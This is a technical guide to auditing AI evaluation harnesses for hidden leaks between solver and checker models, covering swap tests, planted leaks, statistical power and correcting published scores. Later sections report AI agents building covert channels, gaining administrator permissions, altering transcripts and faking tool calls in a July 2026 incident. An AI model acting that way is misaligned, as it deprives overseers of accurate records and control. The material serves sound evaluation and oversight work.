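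Lorup noticed the problem when 22.2% of the tests on the masked model showed the proposer's private text influencing the verifier. The largest shifts came from donor texts that were much longer or shorter than the original, often on unrelated topics. The fix was to use only donor texts with exactly the same number of tokens as the original.

After the repair, the rate from proposer to verifier was 25.3%, so the influence was not an artefact of length. The rate from the verifier's private text to the proposer's next turn fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. These changes are too small to interpret. The second round had 99 usable samples, so its rates correspond to 25 and 2 cases. If the first round also had 99, its rates correspond to 22 and 5 cases, the same total of 27.

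### Direct and indirect influence

Lorup then repeated the test on a larger scale with three checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during related training runs. With five random seeds and 500 samples for each combination, this gave 7,500 samples and 13,734 usable comparisons. These are the shares of comparisons with a shift above 0.05 nats per token:

| Checkpoint | Proposer's private text affects the verifier | Verifier's private text affects the proposer |
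|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 6.9% |

The proposer's text had the larger effect in all 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed. The two columns are not exactly symmetric. Most conversations ended after one exchange, so for 82% to 95% of the comparisons in the right-hand column, depending on the checkpoint, Lorup had to add a standard bridging text and generate a new proposer turn.

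All three checkpoints had the mask, so the influence had to come through the public message and its activations. The model computes those activations while it can still see the private text, so they retain traces of the private reasoning even if the words of the message stay the same. Lorup calls this indirect influence, as opposed to direct influence from reading the private text.

To test the explanation, Lorup also stopped the public message from drawing on the private text inside the model and scored everything again. The shift was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. Lorup points out that this is partly true by construction, because after the cut no path leads from the replaced text to the reply, and the computer does the same arithmetic both times. The result is still a useful check on the test, because an effect of text length or a connection Lorup had overlooked would have produced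 some nonzero shifts. The cut did change the model's computation, since the scores under the real private text differed from the earlier ones in more than 99% of cases.

The study has one author and covers one family of models. The rates varied considerably even between checkpoints, so the 13.6% and 39% figures are weak evidence of what to expect from another system. Cutting a path also requires access to the model's internals, which an evaluator who uses a commercial API doesn't have. Finally, a checker's justification can become slightly less likely while its verdict stays the same.

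### Influence through the permitted message

Between separate API calls, indirect influence can pass only through the words of the public answer. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the information policy.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) judges an AI agent against a reference program that does the same job. In one case, the program reads a secret account number and an email, then computes a summary without sending anything out. The email contains a malicious instruction. Two runs of the agent with different account numbers make two different web requests, each containing that run's number. Two runs of the reference program with the same two numbers look identical from outside, so the agent introduced the leak.

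The reference for the checker is a pipeline that passes on only what the policy allows. The solver's notes can change the verdict by changing the public answer, and this is not a breach because the same would happen in the reference pipeline. But it is a breach if the notes change the verdict while the public answer stays fixed.

An evaluator can measure the permitted influence separately by running the checker once with the full public answers and once with only the chosen letters. If the checker gives 280 correct verdicts with the full answers and 250 with the letters, the solver's explanations add about 30 correct verdicts. That gain is part of the ability being measured when the evaluation tests how well the checker judges an argument. If the evaluator wants to claim that the checker finds mistakes independently, the relevant score is 250.

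### The swap test for text-only APIs

Without token probabilities, the auditor has to compare the checker's verdicts:

1. Run the solver on all 400 questions and save its notes and public answers.
2. Choose donor notes for each question.
3. Run the checker three times on each question with the saved public answer: twice with the real notes in place, and once with the donor notes in place of the real ones.
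4. Count the questions on which the second run with the real notes differs from the first, which gives the floor, and those on which the run with donor notes differs from the first.

The harness should send the three calls for each question close together and in random order. If it finishes one run before starting the next, a change to the provider's model or servers between runs could look like an effect of the swap.

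The test has to reuse the saved public answer. Otherwise, a solver that continues from donor notes might write a different one, and the checker's verdict could then change through the permitted message. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar problem in a method for finding which step of an agent's run caused a failure. Rerunning one step also reruns every random step after it, so even an irrelevant early step appears to have an effect.

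The best donors are notes of about the same length on the same question that argue for a different option. A checker that can see notes on an unrelated question might ignore them, much as the models in Lorup's study ignored canaries. Repeating the test with donors of a very different length is also useful. In Lorup's model, text length was a confound because both roles shared one sequence of tokens. When the solver and checker run in separate calls, the length of the solver's notes should not affect the checker. If it does, the checker is probably receiving the length somehow, for instance through a token count.

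An auditor can't edit notes that are encrypted or exist only in the provider's storage. The auditor can instead run the solver again on the same question, use the second run's hidden reasoning as the donor, and still send the checker the public answer from the first run.

#### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator has switched to a checker model whose verdicts vary more than before. An identical rerun now changes the verdict on 36 of the 400 questions, a floor of 9%. Swapping the notes changes it on 52, an influence of 13%. On 22 questions, both the rerun and the swap change the verdict:

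| | Rerun changes the verdict | Rerun leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Swap changes the verdict | 22 | 30 |
| Swap leaves it unchanged | 14 | 334 |

The 22 questions on which both runs differ from the original, and the 334 on which neither does, don't help to distinguish the swap from an ordinary rerun. That leaves 44 questions, 30 that only the swap changed and 14 that only the rerun changed. If the notes had no effect, the run with donor notes would be just another rerun, and each of the 44 would be equally likely to fall in either group. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 is

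$$p = 2\sum_{k=30}^{44}\binom{44}{k}\frac{1}{2^{44}} \approx 0.023$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so it also counts splits in the other direction. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

If 52 and 36 were treated as independent counts, their difference of 16 would have a standard error of about 8.8 and a p-value of about 0.07. The paired test is more sensitive because it excludes questions that changed in both the rerun and the swap. If the changes fell on questions at random, there would be only about 5 such questions. There are 22, probably because the checker's verdicts on those questions vary between runs and the original run happened to give the less common verdict.

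A p-value of 0.02 is a good reason to look for the route, starting with the payloads of the 30 questions that only the swap changed. It isn't conclusive, particularly if the auditor also ran swap tests on the reference answers and other forbidden inputs, because one of several tests may well produce such a value by chance. A simple check is to repeat the swap with new donors.

#### Failed calls and related questions

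Failed calls need their own category. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, as if the agent had resisted every attack. A harness that records a failed checker call as "wrong" could make the same mistake. If every call failed, the swap test would find no changed verdicts. Dropping failed calls can also mislead, because a swap that makes the checker return malformed replies has affected it. Bounite and Iklassov therefore leave such cases out of the influence measure but report separately how many were usable in only one of two runs.

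McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. The 400 cases in Bounite and Iklassov's main benchmark come from only ten scenarios. When they tested whether sorting the tool list changed the results, the effect was significant for three agents if they treated each case as a unit, but for only two if they treated each scenario as a unit. If the 400 questions in the example came in groups of eight about the same passage, the auditor should compute the excess of changed verdicts for each passage. If there were no effect, each of the 50 values would be as likely to be positive as negative. The auditor can then flip their signs at random many times to see how often chance would produce a total as large as the observed one.

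### Comparing how often each verdict occurs

Counting changed verdicts can miss an effect however many questions there are. Suppose the checker returns "right" on a question with probability $p$ when the real notes are in place and $q$ when the donor notes are. Two runs with the real notes disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and one run of each kind disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The difference is

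$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

This is zero if $p = 0.5$, whatever $q$ is, which explains the earlier case with 50% and 60%. It can also be negative. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.9$, two ordinary runs disagree 42% of the time, but an ordinary run and a swapped run disagree only 34% of the time.

With a real leak, swapping the notes could easily change fewer verdicts than a rerun. If the solver's notes contain "torn between B and C", a checker that reads them may waver. Donor notes with a confident argument for one option would make its verdicts steadier. An auditor who looked only for an excess over the rerun floor would then miss the leak.

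The remedy is to run the checker several times on each question with each set of notes and compare how often it returns "right". With ten runs for each set, this takes 8,000 calls. Let $f_c$ be the share of "right" verdicts on question $c$ with the real notes and $f'_c$ the share with the donor notes. The average of $f'_c - f_c$ over all questions detects a leak that pushes the checker mostly in one direction. If a leak pushes some questions towards "right" and others towards "wrong", the average can be zero, and the auditor needs a sum that can't cancel out:

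$$S = \sum_{c}(f_c - f'_c)^2$$

To estimate how large $S$ would be by chance, the auditor shuffles each question's 20 verdicts between the two groups, recomputes $S$, and repeats this several thousand times. The randomization test for comparing defences works the same way, but shuffles whole runs instead of single verdicts.

Suppose that, with the real notes, the checker returns "right" half the time on every question, and that the donor notes raise this to 60% on 200 questions and lower it to 40% on the other 200. The overall share of "right" verdicts and the expected number of changed verdicts stay the same, but $S$ averages 23.6 instead of the 20 expected without an effect. Its standard deviation under chance is about 1.4, so the difference is about two and a half standard deviations, and more runs per question would make it clearer. An evaluator with access to token probabilities could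 read the 50% and 60% directly from two calls, provided the checker gives its verdict without reasoning first.

To save money, the auditor can repeat runs only on questions where the checker has given inconsistent verdicts before. On the other questions, a leak that changes the verdict will usually show up in the simple count. The test itself should use new runs, because reusing the runs used to select the questions would bias it.

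#### Comparing written replies

If the checker also writes a justification, the auditor can test that text for influence too. Comparing one reply from before the swap with one from after it doesn't work, because replies vary anyway. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test for any change to a model's input that needs only the text of the replies:

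1. Collect $k$ replies to the original input and $k$ replies to the changed one.
2. Convert each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar any two replies are by the angle between their embeddings.
3. Compare the similarities among the original replies with the similarities between original and changed replies. Rauba and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.
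4. Mix all $2k$ replies, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and compute the gap again. Repeat this $B$ times.
5. The p-value is $(1 + m)/(1 + B)$, where $m$ is the number of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The random splits have to shuffle the replies rather than the similarity scores. Each reply contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent, and shuffling them would give a misleading p-value. The splits require no new model calls, which are usually the main expense.

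Rauba and colleagues stress that a high p-value means only that the test found no change in meaning as measured by the embeddings. Two justifications that differ in a single word, "right" in one and "wrong" in the other, may have very similar embeddings. The auditor should therefore compare the verdicts as well as run this test.

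## What a clean result supports

An audit may find no leak because there is none, or because the audit could not have detected one. For example, if a search of the checker's payloads finds no canaries, the harness may be clean, or the search script may have opened an empty folder.

A model with an open channel would have passed Lorup's canary test. DeepSeek would have passed the timing test in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, although the token counts in its replies confirmed that the test requests were hitting its cache.

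*Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build the software around coding agents, guards against such empty passes. One test checks that the software doesn't let an agent read a file outside its working folder through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. The test passes if the outside file's text never reaches the model. It would also pass if the link didn't work, so a positive control opens the same link with a different tool to confirm that the outside file is readable. If the control fails, every test that depends on it counts as a failure.

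### Planting a leak

In a side-channel audit, the positive control is a planted leak, a channel that the evaluator opens on purpose to see whether the audit detects it:

1. Copy the harness and open one channel in the copy at full strength, for instance by putting the reference answer in every checker payload.
2. Confirm that the leak took effect.
3. Run every check on the copy and note which ones fire.
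4. Weaken the leak and repeat. A leak can be weak because it affects few calls or because each call receives little information.
5. Close the channel and run the checks again. They should all stop firing.

The auditor does this for every route on the list, about 20 times at each strength, with different questions and wording each time. For the example, the results might look like this:

| Check | Full-strength leak | Fired | Weak leak | Fired |
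|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search in payloads | The prompt includes the whole answer record | 20 of 20 | The prompt includes only the answer letter | 0 of 20 |
| Payload comparison with a shifted answer key | The same | 20 of 20 | The same | 20 of 20 |
| Recall test | The checker continues the solver's conversation | 18 of 20 | The canary is in the middle of a long file | 9 of 20 |
| Metadata-only baseline | Every question code contains the answer | 20 of 20 | 20 of the 400 codes contain it | 11 of 20 |
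| Swapped reference answers | The checker can read the whole key | 20 of 20 | The leak changes 16 verdicts | 10 of 20 |

The canary search misses the weak leak, but the payload comparison catches it every time. The tests in the last two rows are less sensitive than the payload comparison. If 20 codes contain the answer, the classifier should score about 28.75%, only 1.7 standard deviations above chance, and a test at the 5% level would detect that a little over half the time. In the swap test, 16 extra changed verdicts above a floor of 24 are about two standard errors, so the chance of detecting them is also roughly half.

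Step 2 is easy to skip. *SSCBench* (2026), which plants faults in the runs of tool-using agents, checked whether each fault had taken effect and found that 1,189 of 1,191 had. Without that check, the other two would have looked like harmless faults. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) is a good model for step 5. It took one valid scenario for a business agent and made seven copies, each broken in one way, including one that leaked internal traces. The checks caught all seven and still passed the original. But each fault appeared only once and at full strength, so the result doesn't show whether the checks would catch a weaker leak.

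Planted leaks need some variety if a language model reviews the transcripts, because the reviewer may learn to spot the planting. This could happen if the planted line always begins with the same words. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on detecting agent failures, treats a planted fault as invalid if a simple detector can use such traces to tell planted runs from clean ones. The number of planted faults per case matters too. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of planted violations that a language-model auditor found differed between cases with one violation and cases with several.

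An auditor should not call a channel clean if the audit missed leaks planted in it. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tests whether later text can affect a language model's computation at earlier positions, which the design of these models forbids. The researchers planted 24 faults in each of eight public models, and the test traced all 192 to the exact layer. They report a model as clean only if the test caught all 24 faults planted in that model, and otherwise as "not audited". The same rule suits each route in the example, and the auditor should reapply it whenever the evaluator changes the checker model.

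In the same experiments, the signal from a real leak grew with the size of the change to the input, while numerical noise stayed flat. An auditor with a borderline result on a swap test could likewise try donor notes that argue more and more strongly for another option.

### How many calls a clean result needs

If each call leaks independently with probability $p$ and the audit detects every leak, the probability that $n$ calls all look clean is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 calls and a leak rate of 1%, that is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A clean result from 300 calls therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate, with 95% confidence.

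If an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is roughly $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients and had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate of up to 1%.

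If the check notices only a share $d$ of the leaks, the number of calls needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - pd)}$$

| Share of calls with a leak | Calls needed if the check notices every leak | Calls needed if it notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.25% (one question in 400) | 1,197 | 2,396 |

Twenty planted leaks give only a rough estimate of $d$. A check that fired on 10 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. At 27%, catching a leak that occurs in 2% of calls takes about 550 calls, compared with 299 at 50%.

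These figures apply to conclusions about calls that nobody inspected, such as those in the next run. If a script searches all 400 checker payloads, the result covers that run completely, apart from leaks that the search can't recognise. Sampling is a poor way to find a rare leak in a fixed set, because the auditor would have to read 380 of the 400 payloads to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one.

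In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained open-weight models to memorize secret codes and refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they tried all 4,096 prompts that could be built from a fixed set of parts. At least one prompt extracted the code in 30 of 48 combinations of secret and model. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those 30 cases, mainly because 13 of them leaked on seven prompts or fewer. A clean sample of 256 is compatible with 46 of the 4,096 prompts leaking.

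#### Tests that compare counts

The swap test and the metadata-only baseline look for a difference larger than chance would produce, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference they would probably detect. A test's power is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald computed this probability for an international standard that checks whether cryptographic devices leak secrets through signals such as power consumption. At one security level, which requires 10,000 measurements, a single test has a 7% chance of detecting a leak of one hundredth of a standard deviation. The same test flags 5% of devices that have no leak, so a pass is almost no evidence against a leak of that size.

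The evaluator should decide before the test what size of leak would matter. Whitnall and Oswald warn against estimating that size from the test's results, because power computed that way only restates the p-value. *SILENT* (2025), a test for timing leaks in software, lets the user set this size. Its power rises with the number of measurements and falls as they get noisier.

### Calls that share a session or a store

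The arithmetic above assumes independent calls. Suppose the 300 clean calls came from 15 sessions of 20 calls each, and a leftover conversation affects either a whole session or none of it. The audit then has 15 independent observations, and the 95% upper limit on the share of leaking sessions is 18%.

When calls in a session are related but not identical, a common approximation for the number of independent calls is

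$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of calls per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between two calls in the same session. With 20 calls per session and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 calls are worth about 103, and the limit on the leak rate rises from 1% to about 3%. The same applies to calls that share a folder or a database. Taking one call from each of 300 fresh sessions gives much stronger evidence than taking 300 calls from a few.

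Many of Lorup's 13,734 comparisons share a model version, a seed or a task, so they are not independent. Lorup notes that the confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow, and also counts whole combinations of checkpoint and seed. If these combinations were independent, a result as one-sided as 15 out of 15 would happen by chance about once in 33,000 times.

### Many checks and false alarms

An audit with more checks covers more routes but is more likely to raise a false alarm. If $m$ independent checks each have a 5% chance of firing without a leak, the chance that at least one fires is $1 - 0.95^m$. For ten checks, that is about 40%.

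With a Bonferroni correction, each of the ten tests has to be significant at the 0.5% level instead of 5%, which makes real leaks harder to find. The audit caught the weak leak in the swap test half the time, but with the correction it would miss that leak about four times in five. Catching it half the time again would take about twice as many questions.

Repeating a check is often the better choice. If the auditor reruns any check that flags a leak and counts the result only if the check flags one again on new data, each check has a 0.25% chance of two false alarms, and the chance that this happens in at least one of ten checks is about 2.5%. Repetition is not enough for thousands of checks. The standard that Whitnall and Oswald examined also requires a second test to confirm the first, but it applies both tests to every point in a long series of measurements. With 600 points, the chance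 that the two tests agree on a false leak for at least one point is over half.

### What testing can't cover

Planted leaks only test an audit on the channels that somebody thought to open. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of errors in audits of safety benchmarks, raises this objection to planted faults in general. An auditor in July 2026 who had listed only folders and databases would have missed the package service through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. Swapping the forbidden input can catch an unlisted channel, but only if the leaked information changes enough verdicts.

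An audit also can't try every value of a forbidden input. It can come close with the reference answers, because each question has only three other letters, and 1,200 calls would try each of them once. But the solver's notes could contain anything, so a checker might ignore the donor notes and still react to a phrase that appears in one out of a thousand sets of solver's notes.

A provider can change its servers after the audit, as some did after the caching study. Too few attempts can also miss a leak. On two embedding services, which turn text into lists of numbers, the researchers detected the cache only after sending each prompt 25 times in advance, probably because the requests went to different servers. Even the result of a complete check depends on how the model runs. When Feng and Stiller sent the prompts one at a time instead of in groups of eight, one model went from leaking to clean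 because the only prompt that had extracted its secret no longer did. An evaluator should therefore run the audit close to the time of the evaluation, and repeat a few planted leaks and real checks with each later run.

Models can also act to hide what they did. Agents altered some of the transcripts that METR reviewed after the July 2026 incident, and agents on shared hardware have exchanged test secrets when researchers asked them to, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026). Detection rates from planted leaks don't apply to such cases, because no agent is trying to avoid detection when a leak is planted.

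If the logging software runs inside the agent's container, a capable agent may be able to change the log. The harness should log payloads from outside the container, and the evaluator can compare the number of logged calls with the number on the provider's bill. Neither the log nor the bill would show two agents signalling to each other through the timing of a shared processor, since that requires no file or network request.

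### Making a channel impossible

Instead of testing a channel, an evaluator can build the harness so that the channel can't exist. If the checker's payload contains only three fields that the harness selects by name, the solver's notes can't reach the prompt, whatever they contain. This guarantee holds for every possible value of the notes, which no number of test calls can establish. Lorup's control, in which a cut inside the model reduced the measured influence to exactly zero, worked the same way.

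Feng and Stiller give a theoretical reason to prefer this. Confirming a leak is quick, because the auditor only has to run the prompt that caused it. For models in general, certifying that no prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Certification can become tractable when the system's structure is restricted. Their simplest example is a trusted filter that replaces any output containing the secret with a fixed safe reply. The auditor then doesn't have to predict what the model will write, but the filter stops only the forms of the secret it can detect.

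Who controls the channel largely decides which kind of evidence the evaluator can get:

| Route to the checker | How the harness can close it | What still needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text and metadata | Build the payload from an allow-list and use random identifiers | Whether a planted extra field gets through |
| Files | Give the checker an empty container and keep the answer key on another machine | Whether a script inside the container can reach the key |
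| Conversations that the provider stores | Send no identifiers and switch storage off | Token counts and the recall test, because the provider runs the server |
| The web | Block network access | Search logs and new pages, if the checker needs the web |
| Wording of the public answer | Reduce the answer to one letter | How much the explanations help, if the policy allows them |

Building a barrier is enough for the first two routes if the barrier passes its test, which the evaluator should repeat with each new version of the harness. Reading the code or the settings is a weak substitute for this test. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, inspecting the attention mask, the setting that determines which text each position may read, caught none of 96 planted faults, which were in other parts of the models.

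Whether testing alone is enough depends on the claim. Suppose a new prompt improves the checker's score by 8 points, or 32 verdicts. A clean audit of 300 independent calls, with a check that detects every leak, puts the leak rate at no more than about 1% of calls, or 4 of the 400 questions. Even if all four leaks turned a wrong verdict into a right one, they would explain only 1 of the 8 points. But if the evaluator claims that the answer key has never reached the checker, perhaps because they want to reuse the questions for years, a limit of 1% is not enough, and the key has to be stored where the checker can't access it.

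A report of a clean result should state these limits. For the example, it might read: "The harness builds each checker payload from three permitted fields, and the audit detected a planted fourth field in all 20 trials. The swap test would have had about an even chance of missing a leak that changed 16 verdicts. We did not audit the provider's servers after the day of the run."

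## Reporting a failed audit

Suppose the audit in the example finds a leak. The harness loads 100 of the 400 questions from an older file, and for those questions the checker's template inserts the whole database record, including the reference answer. The evaluator has already published a score of 310 correct verdicts, or 77.5%, and now has to work out how much of that score is still valid.

### Stopping the run and keeping the evidence

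The evaluator should stop the evaluation and copy every log, container and shared store before changing anything. Some evidence, such as OpenAI's code containers, expires within minutes.

A repair can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages through a package service, which OpenAI replaced with a fresh copy on July 6, 2026. OpenAI says this erased what earlier agents had left there. METR analysed later messages from a copy made on July 20. OpenAI says that by July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran the service. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

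### Finding the exposed cases

The search for exposed cases should start from the cause of the leak. An evaluator who looks only for suspiciously good verdicts will miss questions where the checker saw the answer and was still wrong. In the example, a search of the payload log finds the reference answer in 100 checker payloads, one for each of the 100 questions from the older file. Every other question counts as unexposed. Any question whose payload was missing from the log would need a separate label, "unknown".

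When an audit relies on agent transcripts, the first count of affected answers is usually too low. Anthropic screened Claude Opus 4.6's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, for cases where the agent had found the answer online. A model reviewed all the transcripts, people checked each one it flagged, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. An improved version of the screening later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

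The evaluator can estimate how many cases a search has missed. METR picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and checked whether its set of about 1,300 transcripts contained the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. An evaluator whose answer file leaked through a shared folder could pick random entries from the server's access log and check whether each belongs to a case the search already found.

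### Separating exposure from use

The payload search has already established the breach. To measure use, the evaluator closes the leak and reruns the 100 exposed questions with the same saved public answers:

| | Correct after the repair | Incorrect after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the leak | 66 | 31 | 97 |
| Incorrect with the leak | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

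The rerun changed 33 verdicts. At the floor of 6%, an identical rerun would change about six, so the checker clearly used the answers. The table can't show which of the 66 verdicts that were correct both times also relied on them. A reviewer can sometimes tell whether a single agent run used a leaked answer, as with the 0-to-3 scale, because the agent may visibly copy the official solution, but a one-word verdict contains no such evidence.

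If the rerun had changed only six or seven verdicts, the evaluator could have kept the original score but would still have had to report the breach.

### Four ways to treat the exposed cases

The checker was correct on 213 of the 300 unexposed questions. The final score depends on what the evaluator does with the other 100:

| Response | Score | When it suits | How it biases the score |
|---|---|---|---|
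| Mark the exposed cases wrong | 213 of 400, or 53.25% | There are few cases, or a rerun is very expensive | Too low, because the checker would have got many of them right anyway |
| Drop them | 213 of 300, or 71.0% | The model or the test environment is no longer available | Too high if the exposed questions were harder than the rest, too low if they were easier |
| Rerun them with the leak closed | 281 of 400, or 70.25% | The same model is still available | Little, if the evaluator reruns every exposed case once with the original settings |
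| Withdraw the result | None | Nobody can tell which cases the leak reached, or it reached most of them | None, but valid data is lost |

Marking the exposed cases wrong gives a defensible lower bound on the score. With 100 exposed cases, the bound is so low that it is nearly useless, but with three, marking them wrong would lower the score by at most 0.75 points.

Dropping the affected cases works well if the leak had nothing to do with the questions, for instance if a crash affected a random part of the run. But agents that search the web probably search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to run into a leaked answer. Dropping those questions would make the test easier.

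Rerunning is usually best, but the evaluator has to rerun all the exposed cases. If the evaluator reruns only the 97 that the checker got right, because those are the suspicious ones, the three incorrect verdicts stay incorrect and the total is 279 instead of 281. This biases the score downward because the rerun can remove lucky successes without correcting unlucky failures. Rerunning the cases several times and keeping the best result biases the score upward.

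The earlier case of the chained conversation calls for withdrawal, because the leak reached 380 of the 400 verdicts.

When an evaluation compares systems, each system needs the same audit and the same treatment. If the evaluator drops 100 questions for one checker, the other checker's score should leave out the same 100.

The report should also say whether the conclusion changed. If the solver answered 300 of the 400 questions correctly, always returning "right" would score 75%. The published score of 77.5% is above that baseline, but the corrected score of 70.25% is below it.

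### Anthropic's BrowseComp corrections

On March 6, 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores after an improved detection pipeline found more questions that Claude models had solved in unintended ways. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the old and new scores, the number of flagged answers and what Anthropic did with them, so readers can check the arithmetic.

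For a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so the number of correct answers fell from 1,063 to 1,060.

In the multi-agent set-up, the pipeline flagged 11 answers. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist and reran the 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct and three became wrong, so the score fell from 1,099 correct answers (86.81%) to 1,096 (86.57%).

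The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes the same two treatments. Anthropic marked nine single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the score from 946 correct answers (74.72%) to 937 (74.01%). It also reran 11 multi-agent answers, and five were still correct. The multi-agent score should therefore have fallen by six answers, to 82.15%, but it fell by seven, from 1,046 (82.62%) to 1,039 (82.07%).

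The 11 flagged questions can account for a drop of at most six correct answers, not seven, because five of them were correct afterwards. Either another question's score also changed, or one of the published numbers is off by one. For example, if four answers were still correct instead of five, the score would be exactly 82.07%. The card doesn't explain the difference, which is only 0.08 points. Publishing the number of correct answers next to each percentage would have made it easier to spot.

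The same figures show how much the choice of treatment matters. This table assumes that all the flagged answers were correct at first, as the Opus figures imply:

| Treatment of the 11 flagged answers | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as scored | 86.81% | 82.62% |
| Drop them | 86.69% | 82.47% |
| Rerun them | 86.57% | 82.15% (published: 82.07%) |
| Mark them wrong | 85.94% | 81.75% |

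Marking the answers wrong would have lowered the Opus score by 0.87 points, more than three times as much as the rerun did. Anthropic used this stricter method for its single-agent scores, so they are probably a little too low compared with its multi-agent scores. If Sonnet's nine single-agent answers had been rerun and had also stayed correct at a rate of five in 11, about four would have counted as correct, which would account for about 0.3 points of the 8.1-point gap between Sonnet's two set-ups.

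Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent configuration of each model. The Sonnet card gives scores of 64.69%, 69.67% and 74.01% for limits of 1, 3 and 10 million tokens, and only the last is corrected. The gain from 3 to 10 million tokens is therefore 4.3 points, down from 5.1 before the correction. If the runs with lower limits also contained leaked answers, the true gain is larger than 4.3 points. These differences would not change the models' ranking, but they would matter to someone using the scores to study the value of longer searches.

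### Runs that measured nothing

A failed call yields no verdict, but a harness may still record one. Agent Security Bench reported a 0% attack success rate for four runs in which the server had rejected every request. The benchmark's software starts each conversation with two system messages, but the prompt formats of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B allow only one. Bounite and Iklassov had launched these runs by mistake.

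Partial failures are harder to notice. One of the benchmark's defences puts markers around the user's task. In one run with this defence, Mistral-Nemo-12B's server rejected 71 of 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. The benchmark counted the rejected cases as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the undefended agent's 30.5%, so the defence appeared to have almost no effect.

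In the 329 cases that reached the model, 120 attacks succeeded (36.5%). The rate over all 400 cases would be 30.0% (120/400) if the attacks in the other 71 had all failed, and 47.8% (191/400) if they had all succeeded. The benchmark's published result was the lowest possible value. On the 320 cases that worked in all four runs of the comparison, the success rate was 30.3% without the defence and 35.6% with it. That rise was too small to pass Bounite and Iklassov's margin test, but a defence should lower the rate.

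These audits use a third verdict, "inconclusive", for a run that ended in a server error, a rejected request, a software crash, or a cut-off before the agent did anything. Without this verdict, someone who wants a defence to look good would benefit if it made the server reject requests.

An agent that ran normally but made no tool call gets an ordinary verdict, since the attack did fail. But an agent can resist attacks by doing nothing. In one run on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the warning around the task stopped 110 attacks, and 76 of those ended without a tool call. The share of cases in which the agent used any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. Bounite and Iklassov therefore report that share next to the success rate.

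In the example, if the harness records failed checker calls as "right" by default, the checker scores 75% when every call fails, which is better than the 70.25% it scores when it works. An evaluator should record failed calls as inconclusive, retry them under a fixed rule, and report how many remain inconclusive, along with the lowest and highest scores possible given those calls. A reply with no valid verdict is different because the model did receive the question. The evaluator should decide before the run whether to count such a reply as a checker error.

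Bounite and Iklassov collect this information on a one-page card named after their framework, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects). It lists:

- the incidental settings that the evaluator declared, with the seeds, the ordering keys and a hash of the harness code
- the result of an identical rerun on the same server, which gives the floor
- the measured influence of each declared setting
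- the share of inconclusive cases
- the share of cases in which the agent used a tool

For the checker, the card would list a floor of 24 verdicts out of 400, an influence of 30 verdicts for option order, and the share of "right" verdicts instead of the tool figure. The card's designers acknowledge that it can't prevent misreporting, but it gives others what they need to repeat the comparison with new keys.

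### Stating scope, access and missing data

METR's report on the July 2026 incident is a good model for describing what an investigation could and couldn't see.

METR lists the seven questions it agreed on with OpenAI and notes that OpenAI asked for one of them and set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It also lists what it did not investigate, including whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

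Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't query the model responsible for most of the activity. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

METR estimates that its transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their own tool calls. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data and describes some errors those agents made, including a draft figure that left out a large amount of data.

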